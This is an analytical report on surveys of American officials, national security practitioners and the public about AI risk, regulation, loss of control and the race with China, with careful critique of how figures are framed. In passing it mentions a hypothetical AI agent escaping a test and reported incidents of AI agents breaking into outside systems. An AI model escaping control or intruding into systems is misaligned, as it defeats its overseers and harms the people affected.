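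Officials probably became somewhat gloomier about AI after ChatGPT. The share expecting its overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2023, while the share expecting it to be positive fell from 37 to 22 per cent. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in answers about any of the 17 specific effects. However, because they tested a great many differences at once, they applied a strict standard of significance, which reduces false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss. When each effect is judged separately, the answers on six (jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation) changed more than chance would normally explain, all in the pessimistic direction. These estimates are for Democrats, but the change among Republicans was almost the same.

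The change on regulation was much clearer:

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All | 56% | 74% |

Republican support rose by 25 percentage points. With nearly 300 Republicans in each sample, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 8 points. It is less certain that Republicans moved further than Democrats. In the statistical model, support rose by about 0.4 points among Democrats and 0.7 among Republicans on the survey's five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, but the difference between the two increases falls just short of significance. Democratic support also had less room to rise, since three-quarters of Democrats already agreed.

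The timing suggests that ChatGPT contributed, although Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out the influence of other events that year. The result may also be out of date. The second wave took place two years before the White House published "Winning the Race", and Republican officials may since have adopted President Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China.

Democrats and Republicans differed more over policy than over the harms they expected. Across both parties, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76 per cent favoured retraining for people whose jobs are at risk, and 72 per cent favoured rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair. A universal basic income was the only proposal a majority (58 per cent) opposed. Republicans supported most of the fifteen policies less than Democrats did, so officials who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree on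 a law.

Just over half of the local officials said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Local officials do influence policy, and Hatz and colleagues give the example of Seattle, whose AI guidelines helped to shape Washington state law. But local officials have no say over chip exports, military AI or agreements with China.

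### National security practitioners

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people much closer to those decisions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 current and former civilian officials, military officers and outside experts. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Of these, 47 per cent had served in the Defense Department, 36 per cent in the State Department and 33 per cent in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council.

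IST invited 350 people from its professional networks or suggested by other participants. It offered each $150 for completing more than 70 questions, which took 30 to 50 minutes. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview and the rest online. Everyone answered general questions about AI, war and policy, and those with relevant expertise could add sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

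The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2032. That is ten years earlier than the median in the newest AI Impacts round, but those researchers had answered about a year and a half before, and their question was about high-level machine intelligence, not AGI. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents said AGI would never lead to it. Seventeen people gave their three dates in an impossible order, since a 90 per cent chance cannot come before a 50 per cent chance, so some of these experienced officials were either careless or not used to thinking in probabilities.

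The survey also asked how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, wrongly gives this as the share of people who expected a loss of control "with no way to regain it". A person who puts the probability at 33 per cent does not expect the event to happen. At least a quarter of respondents answered 75 per cent or more, and no more than half can have answered above 33 per cent, so between a quarter and a half thought a loss of control more likely than not.

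Far fewer thought mass deaths likely. According to the press release, 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more by 2050. In the full report, 26 per cent put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. This is not comparable with AI Impacts' median of 10 per cent among researchers, which also covers permanent disempowerment.

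Many respondents must therefore have been thinking of a loss of control that kills relatively few people or none. Some of their written comments describe a gradual loss of human oversight, as agencies hand more work to AI and staff lose the skills to check it. Others may have thought of a single AI agent that escapes from a test. Because the question did not distinguish between these cases, the 33 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of its future.

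### How IST arrived at 61 per cent

IST's main result is that 61 per cent of respondents rated the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 at or above the largest risk they thought society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The figure comes from comparing their answers to two questions. Respondents chose a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent, for each.

Thirty-five per cent of respondents set their limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions. For each of them, IST checked whether the estimated risk was in a higher range than the person's limit, the same range or a lower one. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give.

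| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 25 | 45% |
| Same range | 9 | 16% |
| Lower range | 22 | 39% |

Adding the higher and same ranges gives 34 people, who are 61 per cent of the 56 but only 31 per cent of all 111 respondents. The press release nevertheless attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts", and the report claims in one place that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit. Neither claim is right, because fewer than half of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and the other 55 respondents did not give the two answers needed for the comparison.

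It is unclear whether the nine people in the middle row belong in the total. Someone who sees a 2 per cent risk and would accept up to 4 per cent falls into the same range on both questions and counts towards the 61 per cent, even though that risk is within their limit. The report describes the limit in two ways, as the most risk that society should accept and as the level at which pursuing leadership becomes unacceptable. If respondents understood it as the unacceptable level, IST was right to include the nine.

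The comparison is also hard to interpret because the estimate and the limit cover different risks. The estimate covers a catastrophe caused by any AI anywhere, including a pathogen that terrorists design with a foreign model, while the limit concerns the risk worth running for the sake of leadership. Seventy-two per cent of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest threats from AI to national security. A person who fears such an attack may well want the United States to press ahead so that it has the best defences, and would still be counted as over their own limit. The 61 per cent figure therefore does not show that a majority would give up the pursuit of leadership to reduce the risk.

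### Who took part, and who paid

The sample probably contains a higher proportion of people who worry about AI than the national security community as a whole. IST recruited through its own contacts, and 93 per cent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may over-represent people who think AI is an important issue. Nearly a third of those invited took part, a much higher rate than in the surveys of researchers, but this is not very reassuring because IST and its participants chose whom to invite. The survey also listed the answers in the same order for everyone, which may have favoured those near the top.

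The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, funded the survey. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes the funder as a partner and lists a catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk among the subjects to study. So the survey was always going to cover the funder's main concerns. This does not mean that the funder influenced the answers. IST says that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and two of the four work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. The bigger problem is that the press release opens with the supposed majority without mentioning that it comes from 56 people.

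The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed just before the news that AI agents had broken into outside systems. When the results came out, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers. The responses to one question make this plausible. The survey asked the 42 respondents who chose the cybersecurity section whether operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

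Neither survey measures opinion in Congress. About 16 of IST's respondents had worked there, but these include staff and people from its support agencies, and the report does not give their answers separately. Neither survey covers officials of other countries, so the surveys cannot show whether members of the British parliament or officials in Beijing share these views. Any international agreement to slow AI down would depend on such people.

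### Speed, safety and China

When asked to weigh speed against safety in AI development, 38 per cent of IST's respondents favoured a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. Twelve per cent wanted to prioritise safety strongly, compared with 2 per cent for speed. AI researchers were similarly divided in December 2024, splitting almost evenly between a faster, an unchanged and a slower pace, although the questions were not identical. Neither group favoured caution nearly as heavily as the public did.

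Only 10 per cent of respondents would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Many more preferred systems limited in purpose, autonomy or both. The leading companies, however, are competing to build general-purpose systems that can work on their own, so support for American leadership in AI need not mean support for this kind of AI.

Fifty-four per cent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent thought it would reduce the risk. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were against. Ninety-six per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In written comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if that meant less capable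 AI. One thought the contest between the leading American and Chinese models might matter less than which country's models other governments and armies come to rely on.

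## Polls on how worried the public is

Pollsters can survey the public much more easily than they can survey officials, and they often ask about AI. About half of American adults have been more concerned than excited about AI since the summer of 2023, up from a little over a third in the two years before. The fear that AI could end humanity is harder to measure. Figures from polls taken between May and October 2026 ranged from 27 to 73 per cent, largely because the polls asked different questions.

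### Pew's yearly question

Pew has put its question about AI in daily life to Americans every year since 2021. The results come from McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*:

| Year | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
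| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

A footnote in Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) explains that the question changed once. In 2021 it began with a sentence describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech. Pew had dropped that sentence by December 2022, and the answers hardly changed. The big jump came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the wording stayed the same.

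The latest rise, from 50 to 52 per cent, may be due to chance. Pew questioned 5,023 adults in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. For two separate samples of these sizes, the margin of error of the change is 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,488), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 2-point rise is within that margin, which weighting makes slightly wider still.

The 14-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is far too large to be due to chance. Even if Pew had questioned only 1,000 people each time, the margin of error for the change would have been about 4.3 points.

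The total has been steady since 2023 partly because age groups moved in opposite directions:

| More concerned than excited, by age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

McClain and Park stress the change among adults under 30. For the first time, a majority of this group is mainly concerned, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent. The table also shows a 12-point fall in concern since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64. The article does not comment on this fall, though it is almost as large as the rise among the young.

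Figures for single age groups are less precise. If adults under 30 made up an eighth of each sample, the margin of error for a change from one year to the next would be between 6 and 7 points. The rise in their concern from 47 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2026 would be just outside that margin. The rise since 2024, when the figure was 39 per cent, is clearly more than chance.

Americans have also become gloomier about jobs. The share telling Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026, and from 61 to 73 per cent among adults under 30. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) similarly found that 70 per cent expected a decrease in job opportunities, and Gallup (2026) reports that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

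Fewer people fear for their own household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which 53 per cent worried that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work, while 37 per cent were not worried about this at all. Worry was fairly even across ages, sexes and levels of education. At least 19 per cent of Pew's respondents expect fewer jobs but are not mainly concerned about AI as a whole. CBS News, however, found that people who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

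Polls differ on whether Democrats worry more than Republicans. In October 2025 a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society, and 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans chose one of the two highest ratings on a five-point scale (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

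The gap between the parties may have opened during that year, but the questions are too different to show whether it did. CBS News, polling a few days before YouGov, found that views did not closely follow party. Republicans may be uneasy about AI almost as often as Democrats but less often alarmed. If so, counting only the strongest answer would show a wider gap.

### Fear of extreme outcomes

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of Americans polled in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This included 38 per cent who were very concerned and 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. Another 25 per cent had little or no concern.

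Other pollsters got much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, falls between these two. The AI Policy Institute's YouGov poll of July 2023, described in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), gave the highest figure.

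| What respondents said about AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of it | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters |
| It poses a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos) | October 2026 | 33% of adults |
| It could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | October 2026 | 62% of voters |
| They are concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% of adults |
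| It could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | July 2023 | About 75% of voters |

One person could consistently give all these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would not call it likely, but would agree that it could happen and might well be concerned about it. The 73 per cent is therefore the share of people who feel some concern, while Jain's 27 per cent is closer to the share who expect extinction. Even 27 per cent is high, since most AI researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or less.

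The public worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News also found more worry about people using AI models to harm others than about the models acting on their own, although a majority worried about each. Quinnipiac's question could not show this overlap because respondents had to choose one. AI researchers also name misuse as their main worry more often than loss of control.

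In the September poll, 45 per cent of respondents had no trust at all in the people who run AI companies, 29 per cent did not have much, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Distrust was already high in the 2023 YouGov poll, in which 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

### The Reuters/Ipsos polls

In a poll for Reuters in August 2025, Ipsos asked 4,446 adults from a probability panel about a wider range of fears. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 71 per cent were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently, and that 67 per cent expected unpredictable consequences that people would be unable to control. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77 per cent were worried about political chaos, about two-thirds about people giving up relationships in favour of AI companions, and 61 per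 cent about the electricity AI needs.

The same poll had a question about military AI, which bears more directly on an arms race. Forty-eight per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24 per cent would allow it, and 28 per cent were unsure.

Reuters and Ipsos polled again in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems and companies had called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The share who thought AI was changing society for the worse rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. With 1,277 respondents in September and a similar number in August, the margin of error for that change would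 be nearly 4 points, so the rise may be noise.

In the October poll of registered voters, 62 per cent thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025. Many more, 84 per cent, saw AI as a threat to American workers. Fewer saw a threat to workers from foreign competition (74 per cent), large corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). The 84 per cent is also well above the 53 per cent who feared for a job in their own household in June, but people can think AI threatens workers in general without fearing for a job in their own household.

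### How wording changes the answers

Offering a middle answer can change a poll's result a great deal. In the July 2023 YouGov poll, 62 per cent of voters were somewhat or mostly concerned about AI and 21 per cent were somewhat or mostly excited, which leaves 17 per cent who took neither side. Pew began its own survey ten days later and found 52 per cent mainly concerned, 10 per cent mainly excited and 36 per cent equally concerned and excited. The polls also covered different populations, but Pew's middle answer probably drew in many people who would otherwise have leaned one way.

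Some polls ask about concern and excitement separately. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026), Quinnipiac did so in March 2026 and found 80 per cent at least somewhat concerned and 35 per cent at least somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent were both. Pew's 2026 figures are fairly close to these if people who feel both equally are counted as both concerned and excited, which gives 89 per cent concerned and 46 per cent excited. Pew's totals may be higher because people with no strong feelings also say that they feel both equally. Pew's 52 per cent and Quinnipiac's 80 per cent could therefore describe much the same public.

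Offering a "not sure" option also lowers the share of people who report worry. In the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent of respondents called AI's impact on society negative, 11 per cent called it positive, and half were unsure or did not answer. In the ABC poll weeks later, 57 per cent called AI bad for society. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in that time.

Pew asks about AI in "daily life", while Ipsos's international surveys ask about "products and services using artificial intelligence". In 2025, 42 per cent of Americans told Ipsos that these products and services had more benefits than drawbacks and 41 per cent disagreed, while Pew's respondents were five times as likely to be mainly concerned as mainly excited. What the questions were about may not be the main cause of this difference, because Ipsos also asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, while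 Pew asked how they felt.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults in October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing when they answered. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had a vague or futuristic idea of AI unconnected with anything they used.

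| What the respondent considered | AI products have more benefits | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals (64%) | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society (36%) | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that respondents' answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about. The study can't show that, because nobody assigned respondents a topic to think about. People who already disliked AI may have been quicker to mention lost jobs and surveillance. Overall, respondents were also much more positive about AI than those in the Ipsos poll, with 50 per cent agreeing and only 20 per cent disagreeing, so these 500 people may have been unusually positive about it.

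Larger surveys do find more worry when they ask about society than when they ask people about themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49 per cent chose one of the top two answers for the risk to society, 35 per cent for the risk to the average American and 24 per cent for the risk to themselves. Pew found a smaller difference in a survey published in June 2026. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40 per cent expected a negative effect on society and 31 per cent a negative effect on their own lives.

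Answers also depend on the kind of AI in the question. When Eom and colleagues asked about generative AI, described as a tool for creating text, images or music, 40 per cent of respondents saw a high risk to society, 8 points lower than for AI in general. Their description of AI in general had mentioned self-driving cars, the armed forces, law enforcement, and machines that work without supervision and replace people. Those examples may account for part of the gap, although respondents might have thought AI in general riskier even without them.

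A frightening introduction would probably have a stronger effect. Quinnipiac's September press release introduced the figure on human survival by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but that sentence was written for people reading the results. If interviewers read it out before asking about human survival, respondents would have the danger in mind, and more of them would probably say they were concerned. Many people needed no reminder that month, since 69 per cent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

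### Worry in other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. In the first half of 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about daily life (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were mainly excited. The table shows a selection of countries, and its last column is 100 per cent minus the sum of the other three.

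| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 1% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

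South Korea and Israel were the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. But the low figures for concern are easy to misread. In South Korea 61 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, so 77 per cent were at least as concerned as they were excited. In India about a quarter did not answer. Of those who did, 26 per cent were mainly concerned, still only about half the American share.

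Pew did not survey China. Edelman, a public relations company that also advises businesses on AI, questioned about 1,000 people online there in October 2025, and as many in each of four other countries. It asked whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. Edelman's *Flash Poll* (2025) gives the results, along with the share who trust AI:

| Country | Embrace AI | Reject AI | Trust AI |
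|---|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 10% | 87% |
| Brazil | 35% | 24% | 67% |
| United Kingdom | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| United States | 17% | 49% | 32% |
| Germany | 16% | 42% | 39% |

Brazilians were much more concerned about AI than Germans in Pew's survey, but in Edelman's they were twice as likely to embrace AI and much less likely to reject it. One possible reason is that Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, while Edelman reached only people who answer online surveys. In many countries, Pew found less concern among people who are online almost constantly. The surveys also asked different questions, and someone can be worried about a technology and still want to use it. Whatever the reason, small differences between countries in a single survey do not mean much, though the difference between China and the United States is too large to dismiss.

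Lower concern in some countries could reflect how little people there have heard about AI. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 47 per cent of Americans, and awareness across the 25 countries correlated strongly with income per person (0.81). But Japan had the highest awareness, at 53 per cent, and relatively little concern. Within countries, people who have heard more about AI are often more excited about it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a chapter of the Pew report, reports that 39 per cent of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little.

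Age could also explain some of the differences between countries. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 59 per cent of people over 50 were mainly concerned, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. A country with a young population, such as India or Nigeria, would therefore have less concern overall even if people of the same age felt the same everywhere. Age can't explain the low level of concern in Japan, which has one of the oldest populations in the world.

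Trust in government fits more of the pattern across countries. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians and 72 per cent of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans and 22 per cent of Greeks. Among Greeks, 47 per cent were mainly concerned about AI. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust could make people less worried, or people who see little danger in AI may ask less of a regulator and so trust it more readily.

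Japan and South Korea fit this explanation poorly. In Edelman's (2026) index of general trust in institutions, China scores 80, India 74, the United States 47, South Korea 46 and Japan 38. The Japanese and South Koreans are no more trusting than Americans, yet a far smaller share of them are mainly concerned about AI. More than half of them chose the middle answer in Pew's survey, so they may be more inclined to give moderate answers.

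People in China also expect to share in the gains. In Edelman's poll, 36 per cent of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents thought that generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 47 per cent of the richest quarter of Americans and 65 per cent of the poorest. In China 83 per cent of respondents trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, while in the United States 27 per cent did.

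Some Chinese respondents may have expressed this confidence because they were wary of criticising a technology that their government promotes. Edelman did not ask them about their political leanings or whether government leaders tell the truth about AI, so its poll gives little indication of how freely they answered.

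## Polls on racing China or slowing down

Americans' answers to polls on what should be done about AI depend heavily on the type of question. When asked how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI, around seven in ten give this at least some importance. When they have to choose between speed and safety, most choose safety, usually even if China might get ahead. About two-thirds say AI is moving too fast when asked about its pace. RAND interpreted the wish to lead as support for the government's race with China, while TIME interpreted the preference for safety as scepticism about racing.

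### Rating the importance of leadership

RAND's spring 2025 survey also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI. The answers were almost identical to those about the importance of American leadership. On each question, 72 per cent chose 6 or more out of 10, and 37 or 38 per cent chose 10.

The 72 per cent depends partly on RAND's cutoff of 6, which is only one step above the midpoint. On American leadership, 44.5 per cent answered 9 or 10. Pew's June 2026 poll, which offered answers in words, found a similar pattern, with 43 per cent giving leadership great importance and 34 per cent some. Both surveys suggest that a large minority cares a great deal about leading and another quarter to a third cares moderately.

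Neither result establishes RAND's conclusion that Americans regard winning the race as "a top national priority", because RAND did not ask about any other aim for comparison. In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC asked about six aims. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most also said this of limiting environmental harm and of economic growth. About half said it of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which ranked last.

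According to Labow, Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, workers and innovation, but disagreed about the environment and competition with other countries. More Republicans than Democrats thought it highly important to compete with China.

A short introduction to a poll question can make China seem more threatening. In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation polled 2,076 registered voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). It first told them that China had made rapid advances and that its latest models were "on par with those developed in the U.S." Forty-seven per cent then chose the statement that these advances threaten national security, 30 per cent that China could overtake the American economy, and 23 per cent that they were not concerned.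 Two of the three answers described a Chinese threat, and none allowed for mild concern.

### Choosing between safety and the lead

The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, has commissioned many trade-off questions, in which respondents must give up one thing to get another. In September 2023 it had YouGov ask 1,118 Americans about the argument that it is better for the United States to have powerful AI than for China to have it. The poll put the argument in five ways, and Vox reports that most respondents rejected it each time. In the example Vox gives, 67 per cent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14 per cent disagreed. The question described falling behind as a loss for companies and did not mention military power.

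The institute returned to the subject in June 2024, asking 1,040 Americans whether they favoured "taking a careful controlled approach" or pressing ahead "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Seventy-five per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the institute told respondents in the question that this approach would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which gave voters who feared China a good reason to choose it.

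Support for caution was lower on another question in that poll. Fifty per cent thought the United States should use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23 per cent wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, and 27 per cent chose neither. The cautious option assumed that the United States was ahead and could hold back every other country, so respondents could choose it without accepting a Chinese lead.

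In the same month, a conservative polling group, America's New Majority Project (2024), got a very different result. It told respondents that if America slowed its work on AI, "China and the Chinese Communist Party" might end up ahead of everyone else. It then asked, "Which is greater risk to the safety of the American people?" Forty-three per cent named China becoming the world leader, 36 per cent named rapid development in the United States, and 22 per cent did not know.

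This result does not directly contradict the AI Policy Institute's, because one poll asked which danger was greater and the other asked what to do. A person could think a Chinese lead is the greater danger and still want American companies to keep dangerous tools from foreign adversaries. But a politician could cite either poll as proof of what voters want.

The table sets these results beside two from 2025 and one from 2026.

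| Date | Choice offered | More cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Restrict how powerful models can become, though American companies may fall behind China | 67% | 14% |
| June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country building powerful AI, or outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| June 2024 | Greater risk to Americans' safety: rapid American development, or China leading | 36% | 43% |
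| May 2025 | Get AI right though progress is slower, or advance fast despite errors | 77% | 23% |
| December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| September 2026 | Require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% |

Nearly the same majorities favoured caution in the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, described by The Daily Beast, and the Fox News poll of December, although only the Fox News poll mentioned China. The two polls differed in other ways too, but mentioning China in a subordinate clause does not seem to lead many people to choose speed. The New Majority Project's question focused on China and described a Chinese lead as a danger to Americans' safety.

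More recent polls had similar results to the Fox News one. In Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds of voters put safe usage ahead of competition with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled by his firm, Change Research, in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 poll, most voters supported stricter rules even if American companies would become less competitive globally.

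The prospect of "ceding the lead" to China, which Change Research raised in its question, means little to someone who thinks China is already ahead. Pew Research Center found in 2026 that Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is. According to the South China Morning Post, 43 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans think China is ahead, while 9 per cent of Democrats and 17 per cent of Republicans think the United States is. Many voters, especially Democrats, may therefore have seen ceding the lead as less of a drawback than Change Research intended. Others may have taken the firm's word that the United States was leading.

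*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor, reports on a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of organisations of actors, musicians, writers and other artists. More Americans supported rules for AI and protection for copyright than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The survey measured support for separate statements and did not make respondents choose between these aims. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, since AI companies train their models on artists' work and artists face competition for jobs from those models.

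### Asking about the pace

Poll questions about the pace of AI usually mention neither the drawbacks of slowing down nor how it would be done. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent thought the pace about right. The May 2026 poll for The Economist found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). Fox News asked registered voters about the pace at which the *use* of AI was growing. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 thought it too fast, 3 in 10 were content with it and 6 per cent found it too slow. A person might want to slow the use of AI in schools or offices without wanting laboratories to stop building better models.

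In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. More than half of Republicans therefore disagree with President Trump about the pace. In an AI Policy Institute poll in June 2024, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach. The parties may have moved apart since Trump took up the race with China, but the two polls' questions are too different to be sure.

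In a poll of 24 to 27 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 per cent chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

The 30 per cent can be true alongside the result of a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults a week earlier, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. The CBS News question was about ending AI altogether, while Quinnipiac's option covered only powerful systems and would last until someone had checked them. People who use a chatbot every day could choose that option without losing anything.

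Support for a pause rises further when people can approve of it without rejecting milder measures. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Respondents to Quinnipiac's poll had to choose between stopping and slowing down. If everyone who chose to stop would also have accepted a slowdown, 77 per cent would have supported at least slowing down, close to the institute's three-quarters.

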